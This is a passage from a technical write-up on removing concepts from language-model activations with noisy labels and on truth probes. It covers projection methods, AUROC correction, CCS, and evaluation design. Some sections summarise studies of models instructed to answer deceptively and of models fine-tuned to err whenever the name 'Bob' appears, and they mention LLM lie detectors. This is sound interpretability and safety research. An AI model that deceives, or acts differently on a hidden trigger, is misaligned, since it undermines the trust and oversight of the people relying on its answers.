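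Concepts can be easier to tell apart when their classes are split in different proportions. When 80% of the tweets had one sentiment and ethnicity remained balanced, the algorithm identified ethnicity more consistently. But the sentiment classifier's F1 score, averaged over both classes, still fell from 0.66 to 0.49. Always guessing the more common sentiment would have scored 0.44.

The running example is difficult for AMSAL because y and z are equally common and v_y and v_z are equally long, so assigning the target's labels fits the activations exactly as well as assigning the correct ones. The paper recommends checking whether the assigned labels match the target, because a close match means that erasure may damage the target. Here, though, the correct labels would also match the target on 90% of examples, so the check couldn't distinguish a correct assignment from an incorrect one.

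### Assumed error rates

With no extra information, a researcher can repeat the analysis under a range of assumed error rates and report how much the conclusions change. The table does this for the running example's proxy, assuming random flips:

| Assumed flips | Share of target examples with z | Gap in z between target groups | Covariance with z left by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 0.48 | 0% |
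| 10% | 80% | 0.60 | 36% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 25% | 98% | 0.96 | 75% |

In these data, the rate can be at most 26%, because a higher rate would imply a negative number of examples with the target but without z. Within that range, the amount left by subtraction is very uncertain, but projection removes the same direction in every row.

Related errors need a different sweep. If the proxy may partly track the target, the researcher can subtract k·Cov(x, y) from Cov(x, p) for several values of k before fitting the projection. For the confused rater, the correct value is 0.5:

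| Assumed k | Surviving score | Correlation with true z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | y − z | −0.32 |
| 0.25 | y − 0.93·z | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | y − 0.80·z | 0 |
| 0.75 | y − 0.50·z | 0.45 |

Without gold labels, the researcher wouldn't know the values in the last column, but could check whether a conclusion holds for every plausible k. If it doesn't, even a small gold set may be worth collecting.

### Removing the span of several proxies

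A researcher with several doubtful proxies can also remove all of their covariance vectors together. This helps when the proxies' errors depend on the same feature to different degrees. For example, if two keyword rules both miss z in short texts, but one misses it more often, their covariance vectors are different mixtures of s and the length direction. The plane they span contains s, so removing that plane eliminates all covariance between the activations and z. It also removes the activations' entire component along the length direction.

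The result is much worse if the shared feature is the target y. The confused rater's covariance and the random-flip proxy's covariance then span the whole plane of v_y and v_z, so removing both eliminates all covariance with z but also erases y completely.

When each proxy's errors depend on a different feature, removing the average of the proxies' covariance vectors is better than removing their span. Suppose that each covariance vector is s plus a perpendicular error half as long as s, and that the errors are also perpendicular to one another. Removing one such vector leaves 45% of the length of s. Removing the span of ten leaves 16%. Removing only the average of the ten also leaves 16%, but takes out one dimension instead of ten.

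## Measuring what remains after removal

After removing a concept, a researcher needs to measure how much of it is left, often with the same flawed labels used to remove it.

### Tests that pass by construction

SAL, LEACE and per-example subtraction all remove all covariance with the labels used to fit them, so a linear test on the same labels and examples finds nothing. In the running example, both the subtraction that left 64% of the covariance with z and the projection fitted with the confused rater's labels would pass such a test.

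Even with gold labels, a test can miss what remains of the concept if it uses the same examples that were used to fit the map. Testing on new examples reveals the sampling error, but if the confused rater labeled them, the labels would contain the same kind of mistakes and the test would again show no correlation.

After per-example subtraction, the edited activations depend on the label's errors, even if those errors were random. Testing what remains of the concept therefore requires a second label whose errors are independent of the first's. In the running example, the activations' covariance with a second label falls to 64% of its earlier value, as does their covariance with z.

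### Correcting the AUROC for wrong labels

If the errors are unrelated to the activations being tested, a researcher can work out the true leakage from proxy labels. Let α be the share of examples labelled 1 that lack z, and β the share of examples labelled 0 that have it. (Earlier sections used these letters for error rates given the true value of z.) Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a relation that we can write as

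AUROC on proxy labels − 0.5 = (1 − α − β)·(true AUROC − 0.5)

To see why, draw one example labelled 1 and one labelled 0, and call the true AUROC A. Both labels are right with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the probe then ranks the example labelled 1 higher with probability A. Both are wrong with probability αβ, and the probability of that ranking is then 1 − A. Otherwise the two examples have the same value of z, and that ranking has probability ½. Adding the cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives (1 − α − β)·A + (α + β)/2, which is the relation above.

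In the running example, α and β are both 0.2, so a true AUROC of 0.70 appears as 0.62. Dividing the measured excess over 0.5, which is 0.12, by 1 − α − β = 0.6 recovers the true excess of 0.20, but it also magnifies the sampling error. With 1,000 proxy labels, a measured AUROC of 0.50 is compatible with a true value between about 0.44 and 0.56.

The distortion is worse within a target group. Among examples with the target, 10 of the 370 labelled 1 and 90 of the 130 labelled 0 are mislabelled. The factor is 1 − 0.03 − 0.69 = 0.28, so a true AUROC of 0.70 appears as 0.56.

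Since the factor is the same for every probe, ranking probes by their AUROC on proxy labels gives the correct order. Menon and colleagues show that the balanced error, the average of the two classes' error rates, also preserves the correct order. They give evidence that essentially no other measure does so for every pattern of unrelated errors.

The relation applies to a probe that is already trained. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) show that training on wrong labels adds terms to the objective that can change which probe minimizes it. These terms are constant if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the losses for a score and its negative add up to a constant. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, so a logistic probe trained on proxy labels may find less leakage than a better-trained probe would.

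### Why the correction fails for related errors

Charoenphakdee and colleagues' derivation assumes that examples with the same true value have the same distribution whichever label they have. Related errors break this assumption. After a projection with the confused rater's labels, the surviving score y − z has the same distribution among examples labelled 1 as among those labelled 0, so its AUROC on these labels is 0.50, and the correction leaves it at 0.50. The true AUROC is 0.405, or 0.595 with the score's sign reversed.

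The same labels can also exaggerate leakage. A score that tracks only y has a true AUROC of 0.90 for z, because the two concepts are correlated. The confused rater's labels give 0.95, and the correction raises this to 1.0.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, under certain conditions, examples more likely to have the concept are also more likely to get the label, even when label errors depend on the example. One condition is that the two flip rates add up to less than 1 for every example. The best possible ranking of examples is then the same for the label as for the concept, but a researcher still can't calculate a given probe's true AUROC without knowing how the errors depend on the examples.

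### A sequence of tests

A fuller evaluation would go through these steps:

1. Collect gold labels for examples that played no part in fitting the removal, choosing its settings or deciding when to stop.
2. Train a new linear probe for z on some of the edited activations and test it on the others.
3. Do the same with several kinds of nonlinear probe.
4. Compute the final direction's score for each example and correlate it with z separately among examples with and without the target.
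5. Measure how well a classifier still predicts the target in each of the four combinations of y and z.
6. Remove the same number of random directions and repeat the measurements.
7. Repeat the whole procedure on resampled data to see how much the results vary.

With 400 gold-labelled test examples, half of which have z, an AUROC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. Training the new probes takes additional labels. A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training labels may fail because it has too little data. To check this, the researcher can train the same probe on the unedited activations with the same number of labels. If it fails there too, its failure after removal is not evidence that the concept is gone.

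The probe has to be newly trained because the removal may have disabled only the old one, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. It also has to be tested on data it wasn't trained on. With only 100 training images per concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic regression always separated the training images perfectly but was much less accurate on new ones.

Different nonlinear probes can give different estimates of how much of a concept remains. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its erased representations with three additional types of classifier. On one data set, where always guessing the more common class would give 50.1% accuracy, a four-layer neural network reached 52.9%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, reached 57.3%. On another data set, the neural network did best of the three.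 Researchers should therefore report the accuracy of the most successful probe, preferably choosing the probe on one set of examples and measuring its accuracy on another.

### Checking the direction within target groups

The fourth step matters most when the purpose is to clean a direction for y. The table shows results for the running example with noise of standard deviation 0.1, where each direction is applied to unedited activations. The last column gives the coefficient of z divided by that of y in a regression of the score on y and z.

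| Direction | Overall correlation with z | Correlation within target groups | Coefficient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction: v_y + 0.80·v_z | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Balanced on the proxy: v_y + 0.67·v_z | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Ideal: v_y | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| SAL with correct labels: v_y − 0.80·v_z | 0 | −0.88 | −0.80 |

The overall correlation makes the ideal direction look badly contaminated and SAL's look clean. The within-group correlation corrects this, but it also depends on the noise. With noise of standard deviation 1, the uncorrected direction's within-group correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.18, even though the direction is unchanged. The coefficient ratio stays at 0.80, so it is a better measure of how much of v_z the direction contains.

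### Target loss, random directions and resampling

An erasure method should preserve the target concept as well as achieve a low leakage score. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure a concept by how much a probe reduces prediction loss compared with the best constant guess. They calculate the share of this reduction that one concept loses when another is erased. In the noise-free running example, erasing z with correct labels reduces the share of y's variance that a linear probe explains from 100% to 36%, so y loses 64%. Pont and Garth also tested separating the two concepts before erasure, which raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by about 22 percentage points on average, with similar leakage.

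Removing a random direction tests whether removing any single dimension would have the same effect. This is a weak control because activations usually vary less along a random direction than along a learned one. A stricter control removes a direction that is unrelated to z but along which activations vary about as much as they do along the learned direction.

Resampling only the test examples doesn't capture all the uncertainty in the measurement, because it treats the removed direction as fixed. A direction estimated from 1,000 proxy labels could be 28 degrees from the true one. In each repetition, the researcher should refit the direction, the projection, the probes and any classifier that produced the proxy labels. Training and test examples should be separated before resampling so that copies of the same example don't end up in both.

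Drawing examples with replacement also adds noise to the refitted directions. In the case just mentioned, the typical angle would rise from 28 to about 37 degrees. The average of the resampled results therefore exaggerates the leakage, but their spread is still useful.

### Information the network uses

These probe tests measure what someone could read from the activations. The network may use only part of that information, and to find out which part, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False".

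Tiwari and colleagues split the activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between the two answers. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. They then subtracted different sets of 16 features and let the model continue:

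| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe affected the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It changed fewer answers even though it removed more of the activations' length (13.9% compared with 5.7%).

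Completely projecting out the probe's direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction still affects the model's output. Selecting features by both their alignment with the probe and how active they are, as in the first row of the table, comes close to that figure. The study therefore shows that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses, but it does not show that probes are useless for finding it.

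Tiwari and colleagues also chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, while removing an equal number high only in the probe's ranking changed 8.5%. The order was the same, but the gap was fairly small. The main results cover one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

Removal can also change behaviour in an unintended way. Of the 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features pushed the model towards answering "False" without making it more honest. For a confounding concept, a more direct test is to change z in the input while keeping y fixed and measure the effect on the output, as Kumar and colleagues did with sentence length.

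### An ablation effect that disappeared on new data

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) illustrates why fitting and testing need separate data. Liu classified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers to medical exam questions as factual errors, faulty logic or "overthinking". An error counted as overthinking if the model usually answered the question correctly but got it wrong in a particular long chain of reasoning.

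A classifier could use the activations to distinguish the three kinds of error with 51.4% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Liu then removed three directions, each the difference between the mean activation for correct answers and the mean for one kind of error. Accuracy fell to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. This seemed to show that the three directions contained the information the classifier needed.

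But when Liu fitted the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Liu concludes that the original drop came from overfitting. The below-chance result was already a warning sign, because removing these directions makes the class means equal over the whole data set. A classifier trained on one part can then learn a pattern that is reversed in the other, as happens with balanced designs in cross-validation. Liu couldn't detect this problem by comparing against random directions, because those weren't fitted to the labels.

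Liu also tested whether removal affected the model's answers. Projecting out the difference of means for overthinking reduced accuracy on 1,273 exam questions by 3.6 percentage points. The abstract calls this method LEACE, but it is the orthogonal projection used in SAL. According to a footnote, the full LEACE projection remains untested.

On a subset of 300 questions, the same removal reduced accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing each of ten random directions changed it by between −2.0 and +3.3 points. Removing the overthinking direction therefore reduced accuracy more than removing any of the random ones, but a direction with no special role would do so by chance one time in eleven. Liu notes that even if the damage is specific to this direction, correct reasoning may need either the direction itself or something else that overlaps with it.

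### Comparing plain and whitened directions

A 2026 forum proposal describes a quick check to run before removing a direction to test its effect on behaviour. The researcher computes the ordinary difference of means, then finds the direction along which activations vary most within each class and projects it out. The researcher then recomputes the difference of means to get what the proposal calls the whitened direction. If the cosine similarity between the ordinary and whitened directions is at least 0.80, the researcher removes the ordinary one, and otherwise the whitened one. The researcher then measures whether the behaviour changes by more than chance would explain.

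The supporting experiments cover two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy, in four model families. In one case with a cosine of 0.54, removing the plain direction increased the behaviour by 3 percentage points, while removing the whitened one reduced it by 17. However, the threshold of 0.80 comes from the same experiments that support it, so its accuracy on other concepts is unknown. Liu reports a similar comparison with a different kind of whitening. The cosine was 0.86, and removing the whitened direction reduced exam accuracy by 2.1 points instead of 3.6, a change that was not statistically significant.

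In the running example, the check barely works. Within each target group the activations vary most along v_z, so the whitened direction is v_y. Its cosine with v_y + 0.8·v_z is 0.78, slightly below the threshold, so the researcher would correctly choose v_y. If y and z agreed on 85% of examples instead of 90%, the cosine would be 0.82, and the researcher would keep a direction that still contained 0.7·v_z. Because the check uses no labels for z, it also works only if z is the main source of variation within each group. If the topic of the texts varies more, the check removes topic instead of z.

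## Separating what is true from what people believe

People supply most of the labels for training truth probes and are sometimes wrong, so a probe trained on these labels may track what people believe instead of what is true. Removing belief from the probe's direction requires labels for what people believe, and those labels also contain mistakes. The running example fits this case if y is 1 for true statements and z is 1 for statements that most people believe. Common misconceptions and surprising truths then make up the 10% of examples where y and z differ.

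### Truth-like features and contrast pairs

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a way to look for truth in activations without labels, using the rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. Burns calls features that obey such rules *truth-like*. He pointed out that a network trained on human text may have several, including one for whether a statement is true and one for whether a person would say it is. He expected few enough of them that a little extra information would identify the right one. For example, on questions too hard for people, a feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. This test wouldn't work on misconceptions, because people are confident in their wrong answers.

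The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has three steps:

1. Append "Yes" to a question, then "No" to the same question, and record the activation at the appended word each time. Call the two activations x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each x⁺ and the mean of all the "No" activations from each x⁻. Before this step, most of the difference between x⁺ and x⁻ probably comes from the word itself.
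3. Find a linear probe with outputs p between 0 and 1 that minimizes the average of

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term favors confident outputs, because otherwise a probe could minimize the first by always outputting 0.5. Swapping "true" and "false" hardly changes the loss, so the researcher still needs a few labels to decide which end of the direction means "true".

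Step 2 is per-example subtraction with perfect labels, because the researcher knows which word she appended. But it doesn't remove belief, which reverses along with truth: someone who believes the answer is "Yes" rejects "No". If y and z describe the "Yes" version, the normalized activations in the running example are

x⁺ = (y − ½)·v_y + (z − ½)·v_z + noise

x⁻ = −(y − ½)·v_y − (z − ½)·v_z + noise

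Apart from noise, x⁻ is the negative of x⁺, so every direction in the plane of v_y and v_z is equally consistent. The confidence term therefore determines the choice between truth and belief.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) found that the confidence term favours directions along which activations vary strongly. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, probes trained with only the confidence term averaged 81–100% accuracy, compared with 60–70% for probes trained with only the consistency term. In the running example, the direction of greatest variance is v_y + v_z, which is 45 degrees from v_y, compared with 39 degrees for the ordinary difference of means. If v_z were twice as long as v_y, the direction of greatest variance would be 67 degrees from v_y, and the probe would mostly track belief.

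### More than 20 probes with similar accuracy

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested whether CCS finds a unique direction by running it repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. Removing the first direction reduced it from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so Roger estimated that identifying the one for the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of extra information, far more than Burns had hoped. Even probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets after labels were used to choose their sign.

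Twenty accurate probes can all detect the same concept. A commenter on Roger's post gave an example in which every entry of the activation equals the same number X plus a tiny independent error. Each entry predicts X almost perfectly, so the entries carry the same information even though their directions are perpendicular. Subtracting the average of the entries from each one removes X.

Roger's own data fit this pattern. When he projected out the difference of means between true and false statements, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. This fits the earlier comparison of INLP with SAL. A CCS developer replied that the result suggested a single truth-like feature, and that the important question was whether the 20 probes classified statements differently.

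Neither experiment rules out a separate feature for belief. On ordinary test questions, truth and belief nearly always agree, so probes for either would have similar accuracy. Projecting out the covariance with truth can also leave information about belief. In the running example, it leaves the score z − 0.8·y, which has no covariance with truth but, when there is no noise, has a correlation of 0.6 with belief. Comparing the 20 probes' answers to questions about misconceptions would be more informative.

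### Models fine-tuned to make mistakes for "Bob"

To test probes on known errors, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models using 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to make errors that followed a rule for each dataset when "Bob" did. In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

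Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the performance of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is that of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in his prompts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 89% of the gap between them. A harder test used probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

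| Probe | Training questions | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 75% |
| Difference of means | Alice, easy | 69% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |
| Top principal component of pair differences | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Top principal component of pair differences | All | 36% |

The last four rows show methods that use labels only to choose the sign. Access to all the questions made these methods worse, though it should have been their advantage. One possible reason is that Bob's answers also reverse under negation, so including his prompts gave the methods another consistent feature to find. Probes in middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

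These results are encouraging for truth probes, but human belief is a harder case. Alice's labels are correct even on questions that Bob would get wrong, so the training data can separate truth from Bob's rule. When people label the data, they mislabel exactly the statements that would separate truth from what they believe. Bob's errors also come from a short period of fine-tuning, while human misconceptions appear throughout the text used to pretrain models.

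EleutherAI tried to improve on CCS with VINC-S, which it tested on the same models. VINC-S looks for a direction along which activations vary strongly, statements and their negations get opposite scores, and paraphrases get similar ones. It can also use labels. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of a single matrix, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point, whereas the result of CCS does.

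VINC-S also uses LEACE to erase information about which half of the contrast pair an activation comes from and which paraphrase produced it. The researcher knows both exactly, so the labels have no errors, but this erasure doesn't remove information about human belief.

The best versions of VINC-S had an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference of means and 0.611 for the principal component method. EleutherAI selected those versions from a sweep over many settings, which favours VINC-S in this comparison. It describes the project's empirical work as largely unsuccessful. Rewarding opposite scores for negations reduced performance, while rewarding variance improved it. As in Schouten and Bloem's experiments, logical consistency contributed less than its role in the theory suggests.

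### When another feature is more prominent than truth

If these methods favour high-variance features, they should fail when another feature varies more than truth does. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The methods tested included CCS, principal components, prompting without correct labels, and probes trained on easy number comparisons.

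The LIAR dataset contains political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. When it asked about correctness, the answers still matched leaning better, except those from ensembles that combined many principal components.

The same thing happened with Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexually explicit labels, or better. The exception this time was a form of prompting that repeatedly reuses the model's own answers as examples. The principal component ensembles avoided the wrong feature on LIAR but not here, and no method was reliable across the tests.

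Correctness and leaning are uncorrelated in LIAR, so correlated concepts in the data didn't cause the failure. If y and z were uncorrelated in the running example, the direction of greatest variance would be exactly v_z whenever v_z was even slightly longer than v_y. Choosing the direction of greatest variance can't explain why prompting also failed, since prompting doesn't choose a direction.

Canavan and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to human belief. They gave the model two solutions to a mathematics problem and added that a professor favoured the answer in one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing one solution's punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The endorsement was evidently more prominent than punctuation or tense.

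Labels are hard to avoid when the concept isn't salient to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels the model can predict from one another. The method did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun.

### Which statements would make a matched set

A matched set for truth and belief needs statements of four kinds:

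| | Most people believe it | Most people don't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is the capital of France. | Bananas are berries. |
| False | People use only 10% of their brains. | London is the capital of France. |

Without misconceptions and surprising truths, two cells of the table are empty, as in Jayabahu's perfect aliasing. Obscure truths, such as the length of a minor river, don't fit neatly into the table because most people have no opinion about them. They can be given a numerical label, such as the share of people who would agree, which LEACE accepts.

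The cells should also match in topic, length and the use of negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes in early layers mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, a direction that separates true from false statements but flips sign under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with 10% for a general direction that keeps the same sign for both affirmative and negated statements. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth directions learned from affirmative statements are more consistent with the general one in more capable models.

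Many texts mention well-known misconceptions only to debunk them, so a network may have a feature w for famous myths. If every misconception in a balanced set has this feature and no other statement does, half of the false statements have it, and the difference of means for truth becomes v_y − 0.5·v_w. Using less famous misconceptions would reduce the v_w term, but they are harder to find.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) contains the closest existing set of this kind. It covers 15 historical characters and sorts statements into several categories by whether they are true today and whether the character would have believed them, with 120 statements per category for each character. For example, one statement in Darwin's false but believed category is that the luminiferous aether transmits light. A language model wrote the statements,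 so the belief labels are proxies.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared false statements the character would have believed with false ones on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The direction separating them had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. Since all of these statements are false, truth can't affect this direction as it does the overall difference of means for z. But most pairs of unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular directions can still produce correlated scores.

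After Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters, falsehoods that the characters believed had an average truth score of 0.43, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Most of this effect probably comes from topic or plausibility rather than belief, because matched falsehoods, which were on the same topics but which the characters would have rejected, had similar scores. Fine-tuning raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05.

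A researcher may want to know what a model believes, which can differ from what is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently, over five samples, when acting as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The study discards questions where this answer is wrong, because it tests for knowledge the model demonstrably has. The model's belief matches the truth on every remaining question, so these questions can't separate the two.

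### What removing a belief direction would do

No published experiment seems to have removed a direction for what people believe today and then tested a truth probe. For one type of character training, the change in the model's truth scores remained after Sturgeon and colleagues projected out a direction for the topics of the character's era, but that direction represented topic rather than belief. What follows is therefore a calculation using the running example, not an experimental result.

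Suppose the people labelling statements as true or false are right whenever truth and common belief agree, but report the common belief half of the time when the two disagree. The difference of means for their truth labels is then 0.9·(v_y + v_z), which is 45 degrees from v_y.

Suppose the researcher also has correct labels for belief, perhaps from a survey. Projecting out the overall covariance with belief would leave y − 0.8·z. This would remove most of the signal that makes everyday facts easy to classify, as with the birds against their usual backgrounds.

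Estimating the belief direction separately among statements labelled true and those labelled false works much better. In both groups, the difference of means for belief is v_z − 0.05·v_y. Projecting this out of the learned truth direction leaves a direction 3 degrees from v_y, even though the truth labels were wrong on half of the misconceptions and surprising truths. The estimate depends on the 50 statements per 1,000 whose truth label differs from common belief. If the labellers always reported the common belief, there would be no such statements and the method would fail.

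The calculation also assumes that the network has separate vectors for truth and belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026) studied stories in which a character believes that an object is one colour when it is really another. As the title indicates, the believed and real colours seem to share a value slot. If common beliefs and facts also share a slot, projecting out belief could also remove truth.

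Good belief labels may be hard to get without a survey. A rater or a language model could guess whether most people believe each statement, but someone who knows that a statement is false may underestimate how many people believe it. Such errors depend on the target, as did those of the rater who confused y and z in earlier sections. Removing the overall covariance with that rater's labels left the score y − z, which falls as belief rises.

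This score can't tell ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods, but on a test made up only of misconceptions and surprising truths, it would look like a perfect truth probe that no longer tracks popular opinion. A fair test therefore needs separate results for all four kinds of statement.

Even the full set of covariances may not be enough to tell whether the labels contain errors. The confused rater's labels agree with the truth on 95% of statements. A researcher could conclude either that the labels are wrong on 5% of statements and belief agrees with truth on 90%, or that the labels are all correct and belief agrees with truth on 95%. The covariances among the activations, the truth labels and the belief labels would be exactly the same in the second case if the network's vectors were about v_y − 0.05·v_z for truth and 0.95·v_z for belief, with slightly more noise along v_z.

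SAL and LEACE depend only on these covariances, so they would compute the same projection under both explanations. That projection removes all covariance with belief if the labels are correct, but leaves a correlation of −0.32 in the noise-free case if they come from the confused rater. A drop in the truth probe's accuracy wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because both predict the same linear relationships between the edited activations and the truth labels.

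The researcher could survey people about a random sample of the statements and use their answers as gold labels to correct the covariance. The sample has to include statements where the proxy agrees with the truth, because that is where this rater's mistakes are. The researcher also has to decide whom to survey. A network learns from people who write, often in other places and periods, so its feature for what people would say may not match the answers of a present-day sample.
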